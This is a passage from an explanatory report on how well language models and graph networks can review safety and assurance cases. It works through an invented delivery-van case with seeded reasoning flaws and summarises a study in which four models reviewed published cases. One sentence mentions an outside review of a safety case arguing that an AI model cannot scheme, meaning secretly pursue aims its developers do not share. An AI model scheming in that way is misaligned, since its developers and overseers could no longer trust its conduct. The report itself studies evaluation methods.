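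The team trained the networks on 30 human-written cases and tested them on 11 others. In the test, the networks scored real links and an equal number of unlinked pairs. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen real link gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Method | ROC-AUC on human-written cases |
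|---|---|
| UniGraph | 0.855 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.796 |
| Graph attention network | 0.704 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.687 |
| Three small language models, given only text | 0.509 to 0.588 |

The paper's headline figure of about 0.760 matches the average of the four graph networks. UniGraph's score fell to 0.677 when the team removed the part that uses the graph, so a box's surroundings clearly carry useful information. The comparison with language models is less informative because the largest of the three had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and leading models in 2026 are far more capable.

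A low score for the link between a claim and the test report beneath it could mean that the report is irrelevant to the claim, so a reviewer might want to check that link first. A high score for two unlinked boxes might mean that the author forgot to cite something. But Ikhwantri and Marijan did not test either use, because their data records which links authors drew, not which were sound. They warn that the networks may learn structural patterns "without ensuring logical soundness".

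The results may be weak because the network learns from every link in its training cases, including any that a careful reviewer would reject. It would probably also give high scores to the irrelevant premises in the flight-training argument because they share a subject with the claim above them. A pair of boxes taken at random from different parts of a case is much easier to reject than these premises.

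Searching for missing links would also produce many false alarms. The average test case had about 24 boxes and 23 links, which leaves 529 other ways to link one box to another. If the network wrongly suggested a tenth of these, it would produce about 53 false alarms in a very small safety case. Syntax rules would remove some of them, but a reviewer would have to read the rest.

### What gets lost in translation

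Logic-based checks work on symbols, and somebody has to decide which symbols stand for which words. Graydon shows how this can go wrong with a fictional company called the Desert Bank. Given the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a program correctly derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The mistake is using the symbol `bank` for both a financial company and the side of a river, and the program can't detect it because it has no information about either.

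A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument that remains visible when meaningless symbols replace the words. Software detects circular reasoning comparatively well because it is a formal fallacy. According to Graydon, none of the seven kinds of fallacy that the two reviewers found in real safety cases is strictly formal. A logic program will accept the rule "if the code has been reviewed and has passed its unit tests, it meets its deadlines". Neither premise shows how fast the code runs, but a person has to notice that.

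John Rushby, a computer scientist whose work Graydon discusses, is more optimistic about these methods. He argues that machines should check whatever parts of an argument they can, so that experts have time for the parts that need judgement. Reviewers could also remove an assumption and see which conclusions no longer follow. Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give an example of dividing the work between machines and experts. The main claim in their example is that a device always reaches a safe state after an alarm. A program checks a model of the device against that requirement, written in logic. The result supports one of the three claims beneath the main one, and expert opinion supports the other two. Graydon objects that the benefit of these methods is still a hypothesis, which Rushby also acknowledges. None of the 20 papers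 in the survey offered substantial evidence that formal logic improves safety arguments.

The flight-training argument, which uses specifications as proof of validity, shows why the translation is so hard to delegate. If a translator uses the same predicate for "valid" and "specified", the program checks a version without the flaw, and a translator who uses different predicates has probably already noticed the problem. A language model can still find the mismatch because it reads the original sentences.

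## What a model must work out to detect each kind of flaw

A language model has to make a different comparison to detect each kind of flaw, and detecting some flaws requires text the model may not have. The invented safety case fragment below is for a delivery van with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the van's sensors detect someone in its path. The fragment contains four seeded (deliberately inserted) flaws: circular reasoning, irrelevant evidence, an unsupported generalization and missing context. It also contains a sound inference that looks suspicious.

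```
Goal G1: The risk that the van hits a pedestrian because emergency
         braking fails is acceptably low
  In context of C1: Vehicle description VD-2
  Supported by strategy S1: Argument over detection, stopping distance,
                            reliability and driver settings
    Supported by goal G2: The system detects pedestrians in time to brake
      Supported by goal G3: Pedestrians in the van's path do not go
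                            unnoticed until it is too late to brake
        Supported by solution Sn1: Simulation report (braking software
                                   received each pedestrian's exact position)
    Supported by goal G4: The fully loaded van stops within the
                          required distance
      Supported by solution Sn2: Approved plan for full-load stopping tests
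    Supported by goal G5: The probability that the system fails to brake
                          when a pedestrian steps out is below 0.0001
      Supported by solution Sn3: Track test report (3,000 trials, dry road,
                                 daylight, no failures)
    Supported by goal G6: No combination of driver settings turns
                          the system off
      Supported by solution Sn4: Settings check (12 on/off settings, all
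                                 4,096 combinations tried, system stayed on)
```

A syntax checker would find nothing wrong here, because all the links are legal, the labels are unique, no path loops back on itself, and every branch ends in evidence. A model that receives only this text has one line about each of the five cited documents (VD-2 and the four solutions) and cannot open any of them. An expert might well find more than four flaws in an argument this short.

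### Circular reasoning

G2 and G3 make the same claim in different words. The repetition is harmless in itself, because good evidence under G3 would support both goals. To tell whether the argument is circular, a model has to check Sn1, a simulation in which engineers gave the braking software each pedestrian's exact position, so the van's sensors never had to find anybody. The simulation can show that the software brakes once it has the right information, but not that the system detects pedestrians, because the engineers assumed detection when they set it up.

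*Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), which uses logical rules to test how well language models reason, defines begging the question as supporting a claim with reasoning that ultimately presupposes it. In its example, the Bible is true because it is the word of God, the Bible asserts that God exists, and this assertion counts as evidence only if the Bible is true. In the van argument, which has a similar structure, the system detects pedestrians because none go unnoticed, a simulation shows that none go unnoticed, and the simulation is realistic only if the system detects pedestrians.

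For each piece of evidence, a model can check whether the result would have been different if the claim were false. The simulation would have produced the same report even if the van's cameras missed half of all pedestrians. This check works however the author has worded G2 and G3, but it requires a description of how the engineers produced the evidence. The note in brackets after Sn1 provides one. If Sn1 were just "Simulation report", the model would need the report itself, particularly its list of inputs.

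A good finding would explain that G3 restates G2, and that Sn1 supports neither because the simulation supplied the positions that the sensors are meant to find. It would recommend tests in which the real sensors must detect dummies in the van's path. If the finding pointed out only the repetition, the author could delete G3, attach Sn1 directly to G2 and wrongly believe the problem was solved.

A model can also miss a circular argument because each claim in it sounds reasonable. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examined a related task, checking the explanations that language models give when they look for security flaws in code. VERA, a tool that checks the reasoning stage by stage, used fixed rules to find errors in some of these explanations. A model that judged each explanation as a whole missed errors in 86.8% of those. It rated one explanation error-free even though the explanation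 contradicted itself. According to the paper, such a judge infers coherence from parts that sound correct without checking whether they fit together. A circular argument may be even harder to catch this way, since its parts agree with one another.

### Irrelevant evidence

The stopping-test plan under G4 is genuine and covers the right van carrying the right load, so it would be good evidence that the engineers intended to run suitable tests. But G4 is about whether the van stops in time, and the plan would contain the same words if the van had failed every test or nobody had run any.

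A model can notice this by working out what a document would establish if everything in it were true, and comparing that with the claim. An approved plan establishes that someone chose certain tests, but the claim depends on the results of those tests. The flight-training argument had the same kind of mismatch.

Here too, the flaw is easy to miss because G4 and Sn2 both mention stopping and a full load. But a model can't treat every plan as weak evidence. If G4 claimed that "the planned tests cover a fully loaded van", the same document would be the right support.

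The label alone may not show whether the evidence is relevant. If Sn2 were called "Full-load stopping tests", it could be a plan, a table of raw measurements or a signed report. A model without the document should ask which it is, because calling the evidence irrelevant would be a guess.

Reviewers can recognize some irrelevant evidence only if they know the subject. Gohar and colleagues give the example of an instruction to use a drone's newest-looking battery. Nothing in the wording is odd, but a reviewer who knows about batteries will realize that a battery's appearance reveals little about its health. The van's test plan is an easier case because a reviewer only has to know what "plan" means to see the problem.

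The finding should specify the repair. "More evidence is needed for G4" is true, but the author might respond by adding a second plan. A better finding would state that Sn2 shows which tests the team intended to run, and that the author should either cite the results or mark G4 as undeveloped until the tests are finished.

### Unsupported generalization

Engineers put the system through 3,000 trials and it never failed. This evidence is relevant to G5, but G5 is a stronger claim than the evidence can support. A model can show how much stronger with a short calculation.

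Suppose that the system fails with probability p each time a pedestrian steps out, and that the trials are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the chances in another. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. If the true failure probability were any higher, the probability of n trials without a failure would be below 5%.

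```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n               (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

With 3,000 trials the bound is about 3/3,000, or 0.001, which is ten times the limit of 0.0001 in G5. Showing that the failure rate is within that limit would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same formula, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

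The table shows how little a clean run of 3,000 trials reveals about very low failure probabilities.

| True probability of failure | Chance of no failures in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 (the limit in G5) | 74% |
| 0.0002 | 55% |
| 0.0005 | 22% |
| 0.001 | 5% |

A system that fails five times as often as G5 allows would therefore still have about a one in five chance of passing this test. Real limits can be as low as 0.0001. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions that assessors used this target for the safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Reaching 99% confidence that a system meets this target would take about 46,000 independent trials without a failure.

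The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. All 3,000 trials were on a dry road in daylight, while G5 covers every time a pedestrian steps out. Rain lengthens the stopping distance, and darkness can make people harder for a camera to detect. Another 27,000 trials in dry daylight would make the sample large enough but provide no evidence about wet nights. Gohar and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone concludes that a drone will receive its control signal in the air because it receives it on the ground.

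Two further details could weaken the evidence, and the one-line description of Sn3 does not settle either of them:

- **Whether the trials were independent.** Suppose the engineers ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and each scenario gives the same result every time. They would then have 30 independent results, and the bound would be about 0.1 instead of 0.001. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out cautious bounds for tests whose results may be related, with safety subsystems in autonomous vehicles among its examples.
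- **Whether there were earlier failures.** "No failures" may mean no failures since the last repair. It might seem cautious to fix the fault and start counting again from zero, but *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that there is a more conservative approach. The assessor keeps the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assumes that the repair made no difference. With one failure in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound rises to about 0.0016.

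A model reviewing G5 has to extract the claimed limit, the number of trials and the number of failures, and then compare the tested conditions with those the claim covers. It can pass the calculation to an ordinary program. It can raise an objection without settling the questions about independence or earlier failures. A researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, recommends checking whether a claim would hold in the best possible conditions, with all the evidence certainly relevant. G5 fails even this check, because 3,000 perfect trials still support only a limit of 0.001.

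The model should include the numbers in its finding. "The sample is too small" doesn't tell the author what would be enough, and a model could write the same about 300,000 trials. The model should instead explain that Sn3 supports a limit of about 0.001 with 95% confidence, on dry roads in daylight, and recommend that the author either weaken G5 to match or add other evidence.

More testing is sometimes a poor recommendation. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that autonomous vehicles would have to drive millions and possibly billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Zhao, Salako and colleagues also describe reliability requirements so high that confirming them from failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing. Other forms of verification can help, but Zhao and colleagues consider it an open question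 how to combine these with test results in a statistically principled way. When a claim sets a very low limit on failures, narrowing or weakening it may be the only practical repair.

The opposite mistake would be to accept G5 because 3,000 sounds like a lot. A model that judges numbers by how impressive they seem will miss this flaw whenever the claim is ambitious enough.

### Missing context

G1 does not specify a speed range, the weather or a software version, and any of these could decide whether the claim is true. With the same braking force, a van's braking distance is about four times as long at 60 km/h as at 30 km/h. A software update could change how early the system brakes, so tests of one version may not apply to the next.

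Human reviewers find such gaps in real cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers do not share. The problems the reviewers listed included an incomplete top claim and inadequately defined terms.

To find missing context, a model first needs a list of the limits that a claim of this kind should have. It then has to search the whole case for each one, because the author may have put it in a context element instead of the claim. If the model finds "dry road, daylight" in Sn3, it still has to look for a weather limit on G1, because those words only describe the conditions of one set of tests.

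The speed range might also be in VD-2, the vehicle description that C1 cites. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) treats the documents behind a case's evidence and context elements as part of the safety case, so a speed range in VD-2 would be part of the case even if the model never received that document. A model given only the fragment can therefore establish that the speed range is missing from the fragment, but not that it is missing from the case.

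Yu and colleagues found that models reviewing real assurance cases flagged external documents as problems when the researchers had just not supplied them. A good finding about G1 would avoid this mistake by stating that nothing in the supplied text limits the speed, weather or software version, but that VD-2 may do so. If VD-2 contains the limits, the author can add a precise reference to it in C1. Otherwise, the author needs to write them.

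Language models appear to find it unusually difficult to detect missing information, although this has been measured on text other than safety cases. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. For comparison, they also tested three of the models on finding inserted lines. These three scored at least 86.2% on insertions, on a measure combining precision and recall, and their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on removals. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for a reviewer using one to find a single omission, such as a missing software version.

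Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss gaps because attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to one another, has nothing to relate to in a gap. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but a safety case reviewer has a harder task because there is no complete original to compare against.

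*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task closer to a review, checking medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The paper reports how often a model scored a flawed note lower than its correct version, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered information, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing.

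The model detected omissions better when it had to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. Rewording the instructions did not produce usable detection. Even so, one version of the listing method flagged only 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes.

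The same approach could help with G1, but a safety case has no transcript to draw the list from. The list could instead come from an industry standard or from the case's own evidence, since Sn2 mentions the load and Sn3 mentions the road surface and the light. A model could check whether the claim covers each condition recorded in the tests. Authors could also fill in a form with fields for speed, weather and software version, so that an omission would leave a visible blank, much like the markers that Fu and colleagues inserted.

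A model that simply tries to list missing items may produce a long list that omits the important ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters proposed about 1.1 additions per list even when the list was complete, but when two answers were missing, they recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, added answers more readily but was no better at finding the missing ones. In the van case, such a reviewer might list tyre pressure, altitude and the driver's age but never mention the software version.

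Models can also fill a gap without reporting it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would reject definitions that the researchers had falsified, sometimes by removing parts. In 78 cases, both reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, accepted a falsified definition that at least one other model rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model supplied the missing part itself, and sometimes it noticed a possible problem but accepted the definition anyway. A model with general knowledge of emergency braking could similarly assume that G1 refers to ordinary city speeds, a mistake that a colleague of the author might also make.

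### The sound step that looks suspicious

G6 claims that no combination of driver settings turns the system off, and the evidence is that engineers looked for one and found none. This resembles an argument from ignorance. It also resembles the flawed inference from Sn3 to G5, since both rely on a few thousand checks without a failure.

The settings check differs because the engineers tried every combination, all 2¹² = 4,096 for twelve settings with two positions each. The 3/n bound is for drawing conclusions about untested cases from a sample, so it does not apply here. The step does assume that the check was accurate and that each combination has the same effect every time, but those are ordinary premises about how a settings menu works. Greenwell and colleagues withdrew a finding of arguing from ignorance in the radioactive waste case, and their definition of the fallacy makes an exception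 for a sufficiently exhaustive search.

The objection would be correct if each setting had three positions, because there would then be 531,441 combinations and the engineers would have tried fewer than 1% of them. A model therefore has to calculate the number of combinations before it can tell a complete search from an incomplete one, since the phrase "none found" could describe either.

A model told to find faults may skip this step and attack the inference anyway. The best evidence for this comes from code review. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models descriptions of what short programs should do, along with correct and faulty versions of the programs. In one condition the models only had to say whether the code met the description, and in another they also had to explain and fix any problem.

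On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 correct programs (26.2%) when it gave only a yes or no answer, and 120 (73.2%) when it also had to explain and repair. The number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's wrong rejections rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%. These models are no longer the strongest available, and the tasks involved code rather than safety arguments, but the result shows that changing only the form of the request can make a model reject correct work much more often.

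Yu and colleagues wrote prompts of a similar form for assurance cases. The model must identify an issue, describe it and suggest an improvement, unless it finds nothing wrong and explains why. Yu and colleagues did not count false alarms, so it is unknown whether the format had the same effect there.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for the wrong rejections, and these suggest what an unjustified attack on G6 might look like. In 48.2% of them, a model alleged a fault in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the description. A model might likewise object that a mechanic could disconnect the braking system. That is possible, but it does not affect the step from Sn4 to G6, because G6 is only about driver settings. The objection may still be a reasonable question about whether S1 covers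 everything that matters to G1.

Models can also react to familiar patterns without following the reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* found that models reported security flaws because of how the code looked, making the same mistakes whether or not the flaw was present. Their objections can also be inconsistent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models check formal proofs and found that they sometimes rejected a step for expressing a negation in an acceptable but less literal way, though they more often accepted the same pattern elsewhere. A model could therefore object to G6 but accept an equally complete search in another branch of the case.

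A simple way to test an objection to G6 is to require the model to name a combination of settings the engineers did not try. The engineers tried them all, so the model should report no finding for this step.

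## A direct test: four language models reviewing four assurance cases

Yu and colleagues had language models review assurance cases that other researchers had published. Their experiment, from November 2025, appears to be the only direct test of language models in this role. Four models produced 960 reviews, and one member of the team rated them all. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now several generations old, so the experiment is a better guide to how such a review can go wrong than to how well a current model would perform.

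### From diagram to findings

The team searched Google Scholar for peer-reviewed papers containing human-written assurance cases in GSN. Some of these cases were already public as structured prose, and the team converted the other diagrams to that format by hand.

A full review of one case took four requests to a model, one for each stage. Each stage builds on the one before, but the prompt templates have no place for the results of earlier stages.

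The team compared three versions of the prompt. The plain version contained the first four parts below, the step-by-step version added the steps, and the longest version also added a worked example.

```
Task        Review the case and score it from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors)
GSN guide   What each kind of element means
Case        The whole case in structured prose
Stage       The name of the review stage and a short description of it
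Steps       Find each issue, describe it, suggest a fix
Example     A different case, with a person's review of it
```

The steps varied with the stage. For well-formedness, the model had to list every label, mark any that appeared twice, write out the repeated labels with their text, look for structural errors such as circular arguments, describe each problem, and suggest a fix. For argument criticism and defeat, it had to consider the standard's six attributes, including coverage and robustness, and then list defeaters.

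The two longer prompts also required a fixed notation, which the team adapted from a method for reviewing program code. Here is one of DeepSeek-R1's findings about a painkiller pump, with the wording shortened:

```
Issue(G3, "Overinfusion" is mitigated)
Description(I1, G3, Nothing shows how overinfusion is mitigated)
Suggest(I1, G3, Add pump test results, a hazard analysis or clinical data)
```

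A finding in this form is easy to check because it gives the element (G3), a number for the problem (I1) and a repair. But each finding can carry only one element's label, and a weak inference is a flaw in the link between elements. In the van example, a model would have to list the mismatch between the test plan and the stopping-distance claim under either Sn2 or G4 and explain the connection in the description.

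The instructions also differ from the standard in a way that could lead a model to miss irrelevant evidence. Under relevance and directness, the model has to judge how well each supporting element relates to the main goal of the whole case, whereas a reviewer following the standard compares the support with the particular claim it is meant to establish. The plan for stopping tests is clearly related to the van's main goal, so a model that followed the prompt literally could accept it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their versions of the criteria may not fully capture the originals.

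### The cases, the models and the rater

| Case | Property | Elements | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane management system for cars | Safety | 76 | 77 |
| Baidu Apollo, the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move | Safety | 38 | 41 |
| Pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers | Safety | 27 | 26 |
| Instant messaging server | Security | 24 | 23 |

A fifth case, apparently for a highly automated driving system, served as the worked example. All five are tiny compared with an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages. They were also already in GSN, so the experiment left out the conversion to GSN, which may be the slowest part of a real review.

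The team knew in advance about some structural errors. The pump and messaging cases both reuse some labels, and the messaging case leaves some goals unsupported to save space in the paper presenting it.

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek-R1, all with their default settings. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the team ran every combination of the four models, four cases, four stages and three prompts five times, producing 960 reviews.

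The team had no public list of the cases' flaws to compare the reviews with, so it could not calculate precision or recall. It rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three measures instead:

- **Informativeness** is how concretely the review explains the problems and the suggested improvements.
- **Coherence** is how free the review is of hallucinations, meaning false or nonsensical statements that a model presents as fact.
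- **Usefulness** is how much the review would help someone who is developing or reviewing the case.

Two members of the team, each with at least five years of experience in software engineering, separately rated a random sample of the reviews. They then met several times to agree on guidelines, and one of them made the 2,880 ratings for the full set.

### The ratings

The table gives each model's average over all three measures, all four stages and all four cases. Lower numbers are better.

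| Model | Plain prompt | With steps | With steps and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the best average with every prompt. Adding the steps improved every model by between 0.74 and 1.26 points. Adding the worked example barely changed the average across the four models, which was 2.28 without it and 2.29 with it. The example helped two models slightly, made no difference to GPT-4.1 and made GPT-4o worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that the prompt with the example is the best of the three, but these figures give that conclusion little support. They picked the example at random and suggest choosing it more carefully in future.

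The overall averages also hide a large difference between the three measures. Averaging the published ratings over the four models gives this breakdown:

| Measure | Plain prompt | With steps | With steps and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 3.19 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Coherence | 2.56 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| Usefulness | 3.92 | 3.01 | 3.12 |

With the steps, the reviews became much more informative but only slightly more coherent. Some of the gain in informativeness probably comes from the format, since the rater looked for clear descriptions and concrete improvements, and the prompt had a slot for each. A model can fill both slots for a problem that does not exist. DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall average, 1.95, but that combines 1.24 for informativeness with 2.68 for usefulness, the score that matters more to anyone deciding whether to read the reviews.

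Usefulness also depended on the stage. In each cell below, the first number is for the prompt with steps and the second is for the prompt with steps and an example.

| Model | Argument comprehension | Well-formedness | Expressive sufficiency | Criticism and defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.15 / 2.80 | 1.55 / 1.90 | 3.15 / 3.00 | 2.70 / 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 / 3.05 | 1.85 / 2.35 | 3.40 / 3.75 | 3.20 / 3.15 |
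| GPT-4o | 3.30 / 3.15 | 2.15 / 2.55 | 2.90 / 3.45 | 3.45 / 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.70 / 3.50 | 3.20 / 3.50 | 3.95 / 3.90 | 3.55 / 3.55 |

The models got their highest usefulness ratings for checking well-formedness, the task that least requires a language model, although Gemini 2.0 Flash was well behind the others. Adding the example made all four models less useful even on this task. They may have looked for the kinds of error in the example and overlooked other kinds, but the team did not test this.

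Reviewers look for most fallacies and weak inferences during argument criticism and defeat, where the average ratings ranged from 2.70 to 3.55. An average near 3 could mean that nearly every review was of middling value or that excellent and worthless reviews cancelled out, and the published averages do not show which. If they cancelled out, a developer could save a lot of time by finding a way to tell the excellent reviews from the worthless ones.

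Yu and colleagues also do not report separate results for each type of flaw, such as circular reasoning, unsupported generalization, irrelevant evidence or missing context. They mention circular arguments in the well-formedness prompt, but do not report whether any model found one or whether the cases contained any.

### The models' scores for the cases

Each model also scored the case it was reviewing from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors). The averages for each stage and prompt ranged from 2.5 to 3.75, so all the models rated these human-written cases as moderately flawed. DeepSeek-R1 usually gave the worst scores.

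The team measured the models' agreement on these scores using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They calculated it for each combination of stage and prompt. The 12 values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were negative, so the models agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

These values may overstate how much the models disagreed. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores, so a 2 and a 3 count as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. If DeepSeek-R1 always scored one point higher than GPT-4.1, the two would never agree by this measure, even though they would rank the cases in the same order. The low values still show that one model's score cannot replace another's. Because the team compared only the scores, it is unclear whether the models found the same problems.

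The scores also changed with the prompt, even though the cases were identical. GPT-4.1's average rose from 2.61 with the plain prompt to 3.25 with the steps, and the averages for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose by about 0.3 each. DeepSeek-R1, already the harshest, became slightly more lenient. The increases resemble Jin and Chen's result that models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain and repair the fault. A developer who received a score of 3.25 would not know how much of it was due to the instructions rather than the safety case.

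### What the models got right and wrong

The pump case shows how a small labelling error can lead to a false alarm about evidence. Two of its goals have the same label:

```
Goal G3: "Overinfusion" is mitigated
  (not yet developed)
Goal G3: "Underinfusion" is mitigated
  Supported by further elements, including evidence
```

Overinfusion means the pump delivers too much of the drug, and underinfusion means it delivers too little. DeepSeek-R1's finding, quoted earlier, was correct because nothing supported the goal about overinfusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals lacked evidence and advised the author to add tests or analyses to each. It was wrong about the underinfusion goal, which already had evidence.

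Yu and colleagues attribute the mistake to the duplicate label. A reference to G3 could mean either goal, and Gemini seems to have applied the first goal's status to both. If so, a developer could prevent the mistake by running a syntax checker and renaming duplicate labels before sending the case to a model. The mistake also makes findings harder to count, because a single finding was right about one goal and wrong about the other.

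In one review of the same case, GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated labels, G3 to G7. Overall, the team reports that the models consistently found at least half of the duplicates in a case, but not always all of them. This is the closest the paper comes to a recall figure, and it covers only duplicate labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes identified duplicates but left them out of its suggestions, so an author working only from the suggestions would not have fixed them.

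All four models also missed some undeveloped goals, and in some reviews they missed every one. This is surprising because the GSN guide in the prompt explained what an undeveloped goal is, and these goals had nothing beneath them. The team points out that experts would expect a finished safety case to contain few such goals. Even so, a model that misses them is not a reliable check on whether a case is finished.

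Three of the models could point out elements whose labels broke GSN's naming rules, such as a context element with the wrong letter, when given the plain prompt, but they sometimes failed to do so with the step-by-step prompts. Yu and colleagues had not expected this. The steps for well-formedness do not mention naming rules, so the models may have checked only what the steps listed, as a human reviewer with a checklist can also do.

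The published example closest to a criticism of reasoning comes from the Baidu Apollo case, in which two goals, G6.5 and G6.6, rely on the same operational testing logs. DeepSeek-R1 objected that the logs might not be enough to support both goals if they did not cover both design and operation. This is a sensible place to look, because evidence from operating a system may reveal little about the quality of its design. But DeepSeek-R1 had no access to the logs and could not tell whether they had this gap, and the same conditional objection could be made to almost any evidence. The developer would have to check the logs to find out whether there was a flaw. The output is therefore more useful as a question than as a finding, and it would be hard to mark as either correct or a false alarm.

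The models mistakenly objected to documents they had never received, which especially hurt the expressive sufficiency reviews. The team could not supply these documents because they were not public. The team says the usefulness ratings were poor at this stage because these objections would not help someone who already knew the documents. The ratings therefore partly reflect what the team could put in the prompt, and the same models might have done better inside the company that wrote the case.

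### What the design leaves open

None of the four cases was a control that experts had checked and found free of serious flaws. The prompts let a model report that it found no issues, but without a control, nobody can tell whether the models would have done so when they should. A model that found fault with everything could have received good ratings if its criticisms were detailed and some were true.

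The team also did not have human experts review the same four cases, so the ratings cannot show whether the models found problems that an experienced assessor would have missed, or overlooked problems that the assessor would have found obvious.

Some of the cases may have been in the models' training data. The lane management, pump and messaging cases appeared in papers from 2017 and 2019, years before any of the models' training data ended. A model trained on one of these papers might use facts about the system that were not in the prompt, which could make its review better than it would be on a confidential case. The team included more recent material, such as the Baidu Apollo case, to reduce this risk. But it published averages over all four cases, so readers cannot check whether the models did worse on the newer one.

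Only one person rated the full set, which also makes the absolute ratings uncertain. The paper does not report how closely the two assessors agreed on the sample they both rated, and it does not mention hiding the model or prompt from the main rater. A consistently strict or lenient rater would shift all the averages in the same direction, so comparisons between prompts are more reliable than the averages. The improvement of about one point from adding the steps is probably real, but differences of 0.05 or 0.07 between two versions of the prompt are much too small to rely on.

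Evidence from a related task suggests that a second expert could have given quite different ratings. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed 171 defeaters that a language model had written for a 2024 study by Viger and colleagues, the same study from which Yu and colleagues took their three measures. The defeaters challenged two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator.

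Two safety experts scored each defeater on how well it explained what was wrong, where, and why. They gave each part 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater was that the collider's protection relied entirely on a single system for detecting when the beam loses particles. The experts gave it 2 for both what and where, because it identified the system and the claim, but 1 for why, because its only reason was that the system might fail.

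| Part of the defeater | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, collider |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it is wrong | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it is wrong | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The negative value means that the experts agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance. For the cruise control case, they gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. But both gave mostly 2s, so scores assigned at random in the same proportions would have matched about 57% of the time.

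```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57)
      ≈ −0.02
```

In both cases, the experts agreed most about where the problem was and least about whether the reason was good. The reason is usually the hardest part of a finding for a developer to replace, because a developer who knows only where to look still has to work out what is wrong. Yu and colleagues' definition of informativeness covers the same three parts, so their rater had to make similar judgements.

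Rohlinger and colleagues propose an automatic grader to make the scores more consistent. It converts each defeater's text into numbers with BERT, compares them with the text of the assurance case and predicts the score an expert would give. Its average F1, a measure combining precision and recall, was 0.84. That figure measures how well the program reproduced the experts' scores, not how often the defeaters identified real flaws. The team trained it on defeaters that the two experts had scored identically, so it had no examples of how to settle a dispute. Such a program could grade 960 reviews consistently, but it would repeat any mistake the experts shared.

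### Supplying the missing documents

Yu and colleagues suggest giving future models tools to search for the documents a case cites. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) built a similar search in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, but used it to write assurance cases rather than review them. Their system searched a company's technical files and wrote 70 small security cases for a wildfire monitoring device. The team ran the models on its own computers because companies may not want to send confidential documents to an outside AI provider.

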